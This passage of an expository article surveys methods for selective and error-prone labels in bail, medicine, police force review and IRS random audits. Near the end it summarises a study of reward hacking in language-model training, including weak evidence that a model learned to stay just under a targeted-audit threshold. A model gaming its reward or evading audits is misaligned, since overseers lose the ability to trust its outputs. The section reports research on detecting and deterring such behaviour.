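where α measures how strongly testing follows risk, and β_Δ measures the influence of everything else, such as poor access to health care. Many combinations of these values may fit the records about equally well, so Balachandar and colleagues add two constraints. The prevalence constraint fixes the overall rate of disease. The expertise constraint sets β_Δ to zero for some features, on the assumption that those features affect testing only through the patient's risk. A patient's height, for example, should not affect the chance of a cancer test once the doctor has taken risk into account.

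Balachandar and colleagues prove that fixing one unknown at its true value does not, on average, make the estimates of the others less precise, and usually makes them more precise. In 200 simulated datasets, both constraints generally improved precision and accuracy. They then studied 54,746 women aged 45 or younger in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3% of those women. They fixed the overall rate of breast cancer at 2%, based on published cancer statistics. They did not apply the expertise constraint to age, genetics, race or social circumstances, because each could affect testing for reasons other than risk.

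The estimated cancer rate among untested women depends heavily on the published prevalence figure. If 3% of the tested 51% have cancer and the published overall rate is 2%, the rate among untested women must be about 1%. If the published rate were 2.5%, that estimate would double to about 2%. The model's estimates predicted diagnoses and agreed with known risk factors, which is some reassurance. But a wrong prevalence figure would make the estimates wrong for untested women, the group with the least data.

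Experts can also estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have a recorded outcome. It uses ordinary accuracy measures when the outcome is certain and experts' estimates when it is not. It calls those estimates imperfect and notes that selective-labels methods do not supply the true outcome when nobody observed whether the patient recovered.

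### What the 2026 frontier results can prove

An institution often needs to know whether another model would be fairer than the one it uses and at least as accurate. A similar comparison matters in American employment law, where a hiring procedure that serves a business need can still be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer equally well with less discriminatory impact.

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study algorithmic frontiers when outcomes are missing. They describe each model by its error rate in each of two groups and the difference in how it treats them. A model is on the frontier if no other model improves one of these three numbers without making another worse.

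If selection depends only on recorded features, and every kind of case has some chance of being seen and some chance of not being seen, the data identify the frontier exactly for any measure of accuracy or fairness. Like ordinary reweighting, the method weights each seen case by 1/π(X), so it also fails when judges act on unrecorded details they notice at a hearing.

Liu and colleagues obtain results for yes-or-no outcomes when selection may depend on hidden information. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness by how similar the rates of positive decisions are in the two groups. The fairness measure is still exact because it depends on the model's decisions, not on outcomes, but the error rates are known only within bounds.

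Wide bounds on two models' error rates do not always prevent a firm conclusion about which model is more accurate. Suppose a group has 100 cases, of which 60 have recorded outcomes. The old model is wrong in 18 of the 60 and a rival is wrong in eight. The two models make the same decision in all but six of the 40 cases without recorded outcomes. Those six cases can reduce the rival's lead of 10 by at most six, so the rival makes at least four fewer errors across the 100 cases, whatever the missing outcomes are.

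| | Old model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 60 seen cases | 18 | 8 |
| Possible error rate over all 100 | 18% to 58% | 8% to 48% |
| Error rate if the old model is right in every unseen case | 18% | 14% |

We can still compare the models even though the two ranges overlap heavily. When the models agree on an unseen case, they are both right or both wrong, so the missing outcomes can favor the old model only in the six cases where they disagree. Even if the old model is right in all six, the rival makes four fewer errors. If the same is true in the other group, and the rival treats the groups at least as similarly as the old model does, the rival is better whatever the missing outcomes are.

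Liu and colleagues prove that a developer only has to check this worst case, in which every missing outcome is filled in with the old model's own decision. If no rival beats the old model there, the data cannot rule out that the old model is on the frontier. If one does, there is a single rival that lowers both groups' error rates by at least a guaranteed amount, without being less fair, for every possible set of missing outcomes.

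The proof requires every kind of case to include some observed examples of both outcomes. The October 2026 draft is purely theoretical. Its software, applications and statistical test for settings with hidden information are still in development.

### From bail to police force

In police work, D is 1 when an incident reaches a reviewer who decides it. Incidents can go unseen at several points.

| Unseen case | Who kept it from a reviewer | What the department may still have |
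|---|---|---|
| Force that the officer did not report | The officer, and any colleagues who saw it | A record of the stop or arrest |
| A complaint that nobody filed | The person harmed | A record of the stop or arrest |
| A Chicago complaint closed because nobody signed a sworn statement | The person complaining and, in part, the supervising investigator | The complaint and the officer's history |

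Every method above starts with a list of the unseen cases. A court has a file on each defendant it detains, but a police department has no list of unreported uses of force. It could instead list all arrests and estimate how many involved improper force. Suppose there are 10,000 arrests, and officers report force in 240 of them, about the rate researchers found in Seattle. Reviewers find six of the 240 improper. With no further assumption, the number of arrests with improper force could be anywhere from six to 9,766. If improper force is at most as common in the other arrests as in the 240, the upper limit falls to 250, which is still more than 40 times the lower limit.

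Outside facts are scarcer in policing than in medicine. There is no register of improper force comparable to cancer statistics, which include people who never had a mammogram. Even the random sample in Los Angeles included only reported force. Lawsuits could serve as a proxy for some misconduct, but a person who is too frightened to complain may also be less likely to sue. Lawsuits may therefore match misconduct less well in the unseen cases than in the seen ones.

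Missing complaints resemble illnesses that patients never take to a doctor. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* gives that example, and notes that whether a sick person seeks help depends on their finances and the severity of their symptoms. It writes e(x) for the chance that a true case with features x comes to light. If complaints arise only from real misconduct, then

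complaint rate = e(x) × true rate

If 40% of mistreated people complain in one district and 10% in another, the same amount of mistreatment produces four times as many complaints in the first. The complaint file shows only the number of mistreated people multiplied by the share who complain. Assigning investigators at random would not separate these two factors, because investigators receive a complaint only after someone has filed it.

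Contraction and extrapolation need decision-makers who vary in leniency and receive their cases by chance. Many departments don't assign cases by chance. In Charlotte, for example, many cases go to a supervisor in the officer's own chain of command, so a supervisor who opens few cases may be lenient or may have better-behaved officers. Arnold and colleagues avoided a similar problem in New York by comparing judges within the same court and time period. A department could compare supervisors within the same district and shift if a rota decided who handled each incident.

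Chicago comes closer to the bail setting because supervising investigators are assigned almost at random, as Jordan and Kim describe. A researcher could plot each supervisor's rate of sustained findings against the share of that supervisor's complaints that have a signed statement, then extend the line to 100%.

That line would have to extend much further than New York's, since more than half of Chicago's investigations ended for lack of a signature. Even if one supervisor obtained statements in 60% of complaints, and investigators sustained 10% of those, the rate for all of that supervisor's complaints could be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

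A supervising investigator may also influence the outcome, whereas a bail judge does not decide whether a released defendant comes back to court. A supervisor who works hard to get a signature may also push for a more thorough investigation, which makes a sustained finding more likely. The line would then rise partly because some supervisors investigate better, and extending it to 100% would not give the rate under any single standard of investigation.

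## Do these methods work when the recorded outcome is itself a verdict?

A court knows whether a released defendant came back because a clerk records who appears. The clerk may make a mistake, but nobody has to decide whether the defendant deserves to be marked absent. But when a police department reviews a use of force, it records a reviewer's opinion about whether the officer broke a rule, and the reviewer often works for the department.

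Researchers tend to group the two situations together. The literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found selective labels in diagnostic testing and loan repayment, and also in child welfare assessment, policing and social media moderation. A repaid loan is close to a fact, while a moderator's decision about a post is a judgment. (Bail is not entirely free of the problem, since some studies also count rearrests, which depend on where the police patrol.)

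### The step that the standard methods leave out

A model of force review needs three variables. D is 1 if a reviewer decides the case and 0 if not. V is the verdict the reviewer reaches, or would have reached, with 1 for a breach. Y* is the truth. The department's file then contains

Y = D × V = D × (Y* + Δ)

Liu and colleagues, in their work on algorithmic frontiers, write the recorded outcome as D × Y*, which amounts to setting Δ to zero. Reweighting, contraction and extrapolation all deal with D. At best they give a developer

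E[V | X] = E[Y* | X] + E[Δ | X]

for every kind of case, including the cases nobody reviewed. This is what the reviewers would have concluded if they had seen everything, and it still includes their average error.

In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 uses of force without a camera were unjustified, and reviewers would catch 20 of them. If a lottery sends only 400 of the 1,000 cases to reviewers, they will find about eight breaches. Reweighting counts each reviewed case two and a half times and correctly estimates that a full review would have found 20. The developer's estimate still leaves out the other 180 breaches, because it measures how many breaches reviewers would find rather than how many occurred.

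### What differences between reviewers can show

Reviewers' verdicts still contain some information about the truth if cases are assigned at random. Suppose one reviewer sustains 2% of complaints and a second sustains 6%. Random assignment means both face the same share of true violations, p, apart from luck. If neither ever sustains a false complaint, each reviewer's rate is again (1 − m)p, which cannot exceed p, so at least 6% of the complaints must be true. The two rates set no upper limit on p. If the second reviewer caught only one in ten violations, p would be 60%, and even p = 100% is consistent with both rates.

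The lenient reviewer must also be missing at least two-thirds of the violations, since 2% is a third of 6%. A department could learn this without reopening any cases. To put an upper limit on p, it would need additional information. For example, if it knew that the lenient reviewer catches at least one violation in ten, p could be at most 20%.

With many reviewers and few cases each, the highest rate may be due to luck. If 20 reviewers each decide 100 complaints and all tend to sustain 4%, the highest rate will typically be about 8%. A researcher who used that as the lower limit would set it at about twice the true sustained rate.

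The limit also depends heavily on the assumption about false findings. If reviewers may wrongly sustain up to a share f of the untrue complaints, the stricter reviewer's 6% implies only that

p ≥ (0.06 − f) / (1 − f)

| Highest possible rate of false findings | Lowest possible share of true complaints |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% |
| 1% | 5.1% |
| 3% | 3.1% |
| 6% | 0% |

In the last row, every complaint could be untrue, with one reviewer wrongly finding against 2% of the officers and the other against 6%. In welfare investigations, where false findings are the main worry, a researcher might assume instead that investigators never miss fraud but sometimes find it wrongly. The same two rates would then mean that at most 2% of recipients committed fraud. So a researcher could conclude "at least 6%" or "at most 2%" from the same rates, depending on which kind of error they rule out beforehand.

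Differences between reviewers also limit how often they can all be right. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, shows that if two judges decide for one side at rates r₁ and r₂, they would disagree on a share of cases that is at least |r₁ − r₂| and at most the smaller of r₁ + r₂ and 2 − r₁ − r₂. The two reviewers above would disagree on between 4% and 8% of complaints. If every complaint has one right answer, exactly one reviewer is wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 2%.

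But the law sometimes permits either answer. Fischman therefore estimates error and indeterminacy together, using a curve that shows the lowest possible error rate for each assumed share of cases where either answer is permitted. If the standard of reasonable force permits either answer in at least 4% of these complaints, it is possible that neither reviewer made a mistake.

Judges with similar approval rates can still disagree on many cases. *Judicial Errors* uses the fact that some institutions decide cases in several stages to show that judges disagree on at least 17% of Canadian refugee appeals, although they approve only 14% on average. With that much disagreement, two judges who each approved 14% of cases would approve at most 5.5% in common. The study also rejects the common assumption that a lenient judge approves everyone a stricter judge would.

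Overlap matters in the police example too. Suppose both reviewers judge the same 1,000 complaints. The lenient reviewer sustains 20 and the stricter one sustains 60, but only five complaints are sustained by both. If neither reviewer sustained a false complaint, at least 75 complaints are true. The stricter reviewer caught five of the lenient reviewer's 20, or a quarter. If the stricter reviewer's 60 are also a quarter of all violations, there are 240 violations. If both reviewers tend to notice the same obvious cases, a quarter is too high an estimate of the share the stricter reviewer catches, and there are more than 240 violations.

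### Mistakes that every reviewer makes

Fischman imagines a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly and in the same way, so they never disagree. When a third judge joins and decides every case correctly, disagreement rises and the error rate falls.

Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, puts numbers on this problem. In 290 American criminal trials, judges privately recorded the verdict they would have given, and they agreed with the jury 77% of the time. If judge and jury are equally accurate and err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Writing q for their accuracy,

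0.77 = q² + (1 − q)²

This equation has two solutions, 87% and 13%. Agreement alone gives no reason to prefer either, so Spencer takes the larger and accepts that it may be too high. It is also likely to be too high because judge and jury hear the same evidence and may have the same prejudices, which makes them agree on wrong verdicts more often than chance would. (The trials were not a random sample, so the figure applies only to them.)

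If two reviewers clear the same 980 of the 1,000 unfilmed uses of force, they agree every time, so the formula's larger solution for their accuracy is 100%. Their actual accuracy is 82%, and they miss 90% of the breaches. Adding a third reviewer who clears the same cases would not change these figures.

If all reviewers clear every officer whenever the only other witness is the person arrested, the verdicts in those cases are the same as they would be if every officer had behaved properly. Collecting more of these verdicts would not show whether the reviewers were clearing officers automatically or the officers had behaved properly.

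### Filling gaps where experts agree

One method for selective labels deliberately relies on agreement. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose to learn from the experts in the kinds of case they never open:

1. Train a model to predict, from the file, whether staff will open a case. Staff make this decision in every case, so no labels are missing.
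2. Pick out the unopened cases that the model gives less than a 5% chance of being opened.
3. Treat the staff's implied forecast for those cases, that nothing is wrong, as the true outcome.
4. Add them to the opened cases, reweight if necessary, and train the final model on both.

One test of this method used calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, concerning 47,305 children. The outcome was whether the child went into care outside the home within two years. On the real data, the extra labels made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because few of the decisions not to investigate were predictable enough to qualify for them.

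The researchers then altered the data so that staff investigated only some of the calls they had been most likely to investigate, and no child in the remaining calls went into care. A model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the calls that staff would confidently have dismissed, and the added labels corrected this. But the alteration guaranteed that the staff's dismissals were right, so the test shows that the method works when experts are right.

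De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova state that assumption and leave shared misconceptions and biases to later work. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues took up the question in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Their version also checks that an apparent consensus doesn't come from just one or two people, by calculating how much the predicted decision would change if one expert's cases counted for more. They tested it on real emergency patients' vital signs, with 20 simulated experts deciding which patients needed priority. The table gives ranking scores, where guessing scores 0.5.

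| Simulated experts | Model without expert decisions | Model with consistent expert decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Very accurate on some patients, guessing on others | 0.796 | 0.858 |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All of them turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method still works when the experts' prejudice is fairly strong, because it copies them only where they almost always decide the same way. But when the prejudice is universal and absolute, the model learns it. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that the assumption that consistency indicates correctness "cannot be tested" with records of human decisions. They suggest checking how much the method changes the gap in selection rates between groups. The gap changed by 59 percentage points in the case where the method failed and by 10 to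 21 in the other biased cases. A large change can be a sign that the model has learned a shared prejudice, but it doesn't prove this, since the groups may really differ in need.

On the real hotline data, the newer method gave higher priority to families who later received services and to cases where a social worker substantiated the allegation. It predicted removal from the home about as well as the older method. These results are encouraging, but "substantiated" is the agency's own verdict, so part of the improvement may be closer agreement with the agency.

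Police use of force is a much less suitable setting. If supervisors sent 20 of 1,000 similar incidents for investigation and all 20 turned out to be breaches, the method would label the 980 uninvestigated incidents as proper.

| | Skilled supervisors | Supervisors who approve by habit |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches sent for investigation | 20 | 20 |
| Breaches not sent | 5 | 180 |
| Filled-in labels that are wrong | 0.5% | 18% |

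The training data are identical in both columns. The method adds hundreds of nearly perfect labels if the supervisors are skilled, but it turns missing outcomes into false clearances if they approve out of habit. Before using it, the developer knew only that between 2% and 100% of the incidents were breaches, whereas afterwards the data show exactly 2%.

This method fills in more labels when an institution approves its own conduct more uniformly. In Seattle, for example, supervisors referred hardly any force reports for further review, so almost every kind of report would probably fall below the 5% threshold. The method would then label nearly all of that force as proper, including most of what federal experts judged unconstitutional.

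### Correcting missing and wrong outcomes together

A developer who knows how often reviewers err can undo the error. Rearranging the earlier equation for the average label gives

p = (label rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

Suppose reviewers find a breach in 2% of unfilmed cases. If they catch a tenth of the breaches and never find one that didn't happen, the true breach rate in those cases is 2% / 0.1 = 20%.

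Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, build this correction into training and combine it with reweighting for selection. Let ℓ(1) be the penalty the model would receive if the truth were 1, and ℓ(0) the penalty if it were 0. Training replaces the usual penalties with

for a positive label: [(1 − f)ℓ(1) − mℓ(0)] / (1 − m − f)

for a negative label: [(1 − m)ℓ(0) − fℓ(1)] / (1 − m − f)

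Averaged over the reviewers' mistakes, these equal the penalties that true labels would have produced.

The method lets m and f depend on the decision made in each case, which can matter a lot. Guerdan and colleagues re-examined data from a health programme whose algorithm used medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Costs missed 39% of the patients in need outside the programme but only 13% of those inside it, perhaps because staff watched enrolled patients more closely. Similarly, reviewers may miss fewer breaches in cases a model has flagged than in routine ones.

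In a simulation where the labels missed 40% of positive outcomes and contained no false positives, a model trained without correcting for these errors was right 51% of the time. Correcting for them raised accuracy to 74% with the true error rates and 69% with estimated ones, compared with 77% for a model trained on the true outcomes. When the rates of misses and false positives were both 20%, training without the correction worked slightly better.

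Someone still has to supply the error rates. Guerdan and colleagues show that certain pairs of outside facts are enough to work them out, such as the true overall rate of positive cases together with a kind of case that is certain to be positive. A department might get the overall rate from an independent re-review. But the method also assumes that past decisions depended only on recorded features, and that the error rates are the same for all cases that received the same decision.

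The assumption of equal error rates fails for the two types of force in the earlier example. With equal numbers of filmed and unfilmed incidents, reviewers catch 80 of 300 breaches, or 27%. Correcting both types with that 27% rate gives the following result.

| | Filmed | Unfilmed |
|---|---|---|
| Label rate | 6% | 2% |
| After correction | 22.5% | 7.5% |
| True rate | 10% | 20% |

The average is now correct, at 15%, but the model still ranks the two types in the wrong order. Guerdan and colleagues note that their approach is compatible with methods that allow error rates to vary. To use such a method, the developer would need separate error rates for filmed and unfilmed force, and evidence about unfilmed force is the hardest to get.

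*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) replaces assumptions about error rates with random sampling. Every case gets an automated score, a random sample also gets labels from two people who may be wrong, and a random subset of that sample gets a final, adjudicated label. Because the researcher sets the sampling probabilities, they can use the adjudicated cases to correct the rest even if the automated score is poor. The method assumes that adjudication measures the right thing. A department could follow the sampling plan perfectly and still violate this assumption if its adjudicators had the same habits as its reviewers.

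### When the model's inputs cannot reveal the outcome

Selection can cause problems even when the labels are nearly factual. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studied models that use electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to find patients with dangerously reduced blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm the diagnosis with an invasive test that few patients undergo.

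Three models trained on tested patients ranked a tested patient who later had an artery opened or bypassed above one who did not 74% to 77% of the time. Among untested patients, they ranked a patient who died or had another serious cardiac event within 30 days above one without such an event only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Some forms of the disease show clearly on an ECG and others may not. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets the invasive test only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood test result. Tested patients with normal ECGs can therefore have a high rate of disease, and the model learns that a normal ECG predicts disease.

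Police files could produce the same reversal. In a hypothetical set of 2,000 reports, 50 of the 1,000 that look routine conceal a breach, and 150 of the 1,000 that look alarming involve one. Supervisors open half of the alarming reports at random but only 40 of the routine ones, each because a bystander's video has surfaced, and 20 of those 40 conceal a breach. Among opened reports, the breach rate is 50% for routine ones and about 15% for alarming ones, even though routine reports have the lower rate overall.

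| | Routine reports | Alarming reports |
|---|---|---|
| Breach rate in opened cases | 50% | 15% |
| Breach rate in unopened cases | 3% | 15% |

A model that sees only the reports would rate the routine ones as far riskier than they are, even if the reviewers made no mistakes. Reweighting fails here as it did in the bail example, because the reports don't mention the videos. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, reweighting on the model's inputs left the score in untested patients at 0.378. Weights that included the hidden reason for testing raised it to 0.638.

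Training on a narrower target also worked. Models trained to recognise three types of heart attack scored 0.680 to 0.709 for serious events among untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.310. The heart attack models' scores make it unlikely that the original models failed only because the researchers had to judge them by a different outcome in untested patients.

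By analogy, a police model might be better at predicting whether a report describes a TASER use that the written directive forbids than whether the force was reasonable overall. This would be hard to check, because departments have nothing like the hospital records of deaths and heart attacks in untested patients that revealed the reversal.

### Asking experts about outcomes nobody saw

After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a comatose patient whom they expect not to recover. The patient then dies, which seems to confirm the forecast. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* warns that a model trained to count such deaths as failures to recover mostly learns to predict when doctors limited treatment. Labeling uses of force as clean when no one has reviewed them is the same mistake.

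Of the study's 2,497 patients, 1,429 had no usable outcome because doctors withdrew treatment or another event, such as organ failure, intervened. Three to five experts read a summary of each case and estimated the patient's chance of recovery on a seven-step scale. The researchers then trained models that gave different weight to those estimates. The adjusted models in the table also gave extra weight to patients who were known not to have recovered.

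| Model | Ranking score, known outcomes | Squared error, known outcomes | Average distance from experts' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate adjustment | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong adjustment | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The ranking scores are almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those would miss how much the models' predictions differ for patients without a known outcome. Agreeing with the experts also made predictions less accurate for patients with known outcomes. Since 68% of those patients recovered, giving each of them a 68% chance would produce a squared error of 0.218, slightly lower than the moderately adjusted model's.

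These results do not show whether the model or the experts are right about the other 1,429 patients. The model trained on known outcomes may be too optimistic because the patients it was trained on were less severely ill on average, and the experts may be too pessimistic, especially if they share the outlook of the doctors who withdrew treatment.

Still, this approach has an advantage over filling gaps with the original decisions, because the experts were independent and could express doubt, and their disagreements remain in the data. A department could ask outside experts for similar estimates about uses of force that nobody filmed or reviewed. It could then train on a range of informed opinions instead of clearances, though probably no later event would show which opinions were correct.

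## Which checks find and reduce inherited errors?

A developer needs to estimate how common reviewers' mistakes are to correct a model for them. The most direct way is to have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of cases. The Los Angeles sample of 81 uses of force was large enough to find false clearances but too small to estimate precisely how common they were.

### Re-reviewing a random sample

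Most of the sample should be cleared cases, which officers have no reason to appeal. It should also include some adverse findings. Rechecking them can reveal officers whom the original reviewers wrongly condemned, and including them stops the new reviewers from assuming that every case they receive ended in a clearance.

The new reviewers should not know the first verdict, because it could influence them as an earlier score influences a language model. Deleting the verdict may not be enough, because a supervisor's reasoning can reveal it, as can later additions to the file, such as the follow-up report in the Los Angeles hospital case. A blind re-review would start from the original reports and raw evidence.

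If an institution samples some types of cases more heavily than others, it also has to weight the results by the sampling rates. In Los Angeles, an unweighted count would have understated the false clearances.

A sample with no false clearances does not prove that there are none. If a share q of all clearances is false, the chance of drawing n clearances at random and finding nothing wrong is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper limit:

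q ≈ 3/n

With 30 clean cases, the department can rule out a false-clearance rate above about 10%. It needs 300 clean cases to rule out a rate above 1%. If one of the 300 turns out to be a false clearance, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

Even if only 1% of clearances are false, reviewers can miss a large share of the breaches. Suppose they find a breach in 20 of every 1,000 cases and clear the other 980. If 1% of those clearances are false, the reviewers have missed about ten of the 30 breaches, or a third. To show that they miss no more than a tenth of breaches, the department would need about 1,300 clean cases.

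These limits also assume that the re-reviewers recognise every false clearance in the sample. If they notice only half, the upper limit doubles to 6/n, and 300 clean cases rule out only rates above 2%. If they share all of the first reviewers' habits, they will miss the same errors however large the sample is.

### Correcting many cheap labels with a few trusted ones

A re-reviewed sample can also correct the much larger set of verdicts that nobody has checked. Write N for the number of cases with a verdict and n for the number in a random re-reviewed sample. The corrected breach rate is

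average of Y over all N cases + average of (Y* − Y) over the n re-reviewed cases

The verdicts provide a first estimate, and the sample measures how far off it is. Statisticians call one version of this method prediction-powered inference, because the cheap labels often come from a model's predictions. The design-based method for noisy human labels described earlier uses the same idea.

Suppose a department has 10,000 incidents, half of them filmed, and its reviewers found breaches in 4%. It re-reviews 250 filmed and 250 unfilmed cases and finds 10 false clearances among the filmed cases and 45 among the unfilmed ones.

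| | Filmed | Unfilmed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach rate in the verdicts | 6% | 2% | 4% |
| Correction from the sample | +4% | +18% | +11% |
| Corrected rate | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Approximate 95% interval | 8% to 12% | 15% to 25% | 12% to 18% |

Five hundred re-reviews are enough to put the two types of force back in the right order, which 10,000 verdicts could not do.

The verdicts add little precision to the overall figure. Using the 500 re-reviews alone would give a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points instead of 2.7. The method saves the most work when the verdicts are already accurate. If the reviewers had been wrong in only 1% of cases, the margin would shrink to less than one point.

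A developer can apply the same correction during training. If ℓ is the penalty for a prediction, the corrected training loss is

average of ℓ(X, Y) over all cases + average of [ℓ(X, Y*) − ℓ(X, Y)] over the re-reviewed cases

On average, this equals the loss that true labels would have given. But when only a few cases have been corrected, a flexible model can fit chance patterns in them, so a developer may get better results by correcting a few broad categories than by correcting every combination of features.

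The result is only as accurate as the trusted labels. If the re-reviewers recognise all the false clearances on film but only half of the unfilmed ones, the corrected rate for unfilmed force is 11% instead of 20%, and filmed and unfilmed force look almost equally risky.

### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has checked random samples of tax returns for decades. The first round of its current scheme, the National Research Program, covered about 47,000 returns for 2001, according to *Tax Administration*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The previous detailed study was from the late 1980s. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) puts the later sample at about 15,000 returns a year and describes pressure to shrink it.

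The program was still running in 2026. The IRS's *Campus Compliance Operations Site* (2026), a chapter of the agency's staff manual, requires a weighted, stratified random sample. Examiners may not skip a return because it looks harmless, and they must record what they checked. The agency uses the results to build the models that select later returns for audit, so the manual says the results must be as free as possible from examiners' errors of judgment.

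An ordinary audit reveals only what a selected taxpayer owed. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014 to test whether the selection was fair. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers.

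To see whether Black claimants simply underpaid more, the researchers needed the audit rate among people who underpaid by the same amount. For a group g and an amount k, that rate is

P(audit | g, k) = P(k | audit, g) × P(audit | g) / P(k | g)

The audit rate among people in a group who underpaid by a certain amount is the group's overall audit rate times the share of those audited who underpaid by that amount, divided by the share of the whole group that did. Ordinary audits supply the first two figures, but the third has to come from random audits. For example, if the agency audits 2% of a group, and 30% of those audited and 10% of the whole group underpaid by that amount, the rate is 0.3 × 2% / 0.1 = 6%. Elzayn and colleagues found higher audit rates for Black claimants at every level of underpayment.

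They then treated the randomly audited returns as a small population with known right answers and tried different rules for choosing whom to audit. Each rule selected the same overall share of claimants.

| Returns chosen for audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
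| Largest overclaim of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

Much of the disparity came from the choice of what to predict. The agency's main program for these claimants looks for overclaimed credits, but the people who underpay most tend to hide business income, and they are disproportionately not Black. Better predictions of overclaimed credits would not have removed this part of the disparity.

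Another study, *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), trained its models on random audits to avoid selection bias. It found that more flexible classification models moved audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. Both studies' results concern who gets audited, and neither study could have obtained its result from ordinary audits alone.

Random selection solves the problem of missing verdicts, but the verdicts can still be wrong because an IRS employee decides what each taxpayer owed. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge that even these intensive audits miss some underpayment, mostly among people with the highest incomes. The audits can also overstate what someone owed. When a taxpayer does not answer letters about a research audit done by mail, the IRS instructs examiners in its manual to issue a report disallowing every item under examination. Someone who was entitled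 to a credit but never opened the letters could therefore be recorded as ineligible.

The program also does not re-review old verdicts, since the manual says that selection for the sample is no reason to reopen a return the agency has already examined. A police department that copied the program would learn about incidents nobody had reviewed, but would need a separate sample of closed cases to find false clearances.

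Random audits cost money and reduce goodwill. Critics object that the audits burden people who have done nothing wrong and ignore areas where the agency already knows it will find underpayment. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* measures an audit's cost by the auditor's time, which leaves out the taxpayer's time. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in late 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, so the agency also has fewer people to do the work.

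The 2026 manual lists separate tracking codes for the traditional sample and for returns labelled "AI Select", which it divides into "explore" and "exploit". In machine learning, exploring means choosing a case to learn from it, and exploiting means choosing one that already looks rewarding. If a model picks some of the returns, the agency can still produce unbiased estimates as long as every return has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

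### Audits during reward training

Audits can also be built directly into a language model's training. Wang, Du and colleagues tested this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (October 2026), using a model with 1.7 billion parameters. A reward model of the same size scored its answers, and two larger reward models supplied a "gold" score that stood in for the answers' true quality. Without audits, 41% of the gain in reward during training had no matching gain in the gold score.

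In the audited versions, each answer had a chance p of a check. An unaudited answer kept its ordinary score, s. An audited answer with gold score g received

g − F × max(0, s − g − τ)

F sets the size of the fine, and τ is a tolerance that leaves small differences between the scores unpunished. Wang and colleagues varied p and F while keeping p × F at 1. A simple economic theory of punishment predicts that all these combinations deter equally well. The researchers measured success by how often two other models preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before reinforcement learning.

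| Audits | Share of answers audited | F | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% |
| Rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| No fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Targeted | about 8% | 20 | 73.1% |

When the expected fine was held constant, each tenfold increase in the audit rate raised the win rate by 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare, very large fines seem to work badly because the few answers that receive them dominate the training update. Frequent audits also put more of the gold score into training, which could explain some of their advantage. Results from the version with no fine suggest that this effect is small when 5% of answers are audited, but there was no test of it at 20%.

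The targeted audits checked an answer when two reward models disagreed about it by more than a fixed amount. They achieved the best win rate but checked more answers than planned. Targeted and random audits each added a little under 0.3 points per thousand audits. There was also weak evidence that the model learned to stay just below the threshold for a targeted audit, which random audits don't have, but the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

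The arithmetic of the earlier police assistant shows what such audits could do for an institution. There, unfilmed type B force earned 0.04 more reward than filmed type A force because reviewers overlooked more of its abuses. Suppose auditors who always find the truth check a share p of incidents, replace wrong verdicts, and subtract a fine F for each false clearance. The advantage of type B becomes

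0.04 − 0.14 × p × (1 + F)

Without a fine, auditors would have to check 29% of incidents to remove the advantage. With a fine of 5, they would need to check only about 5%.

But no institution has auditors who always find the truth. In the experiment, the gold score was easy to obtain for every answer, and it also supplied the labels that trained the ordinary reward model. The experiment therefore tested whether audits can correct a reward model that has learned a standard imperfectly, not whether they can correct a mistake in the standard itself. If auditors wrongly clear the same cases as the reviewers, s and g agree on those cases and the fine is zero.

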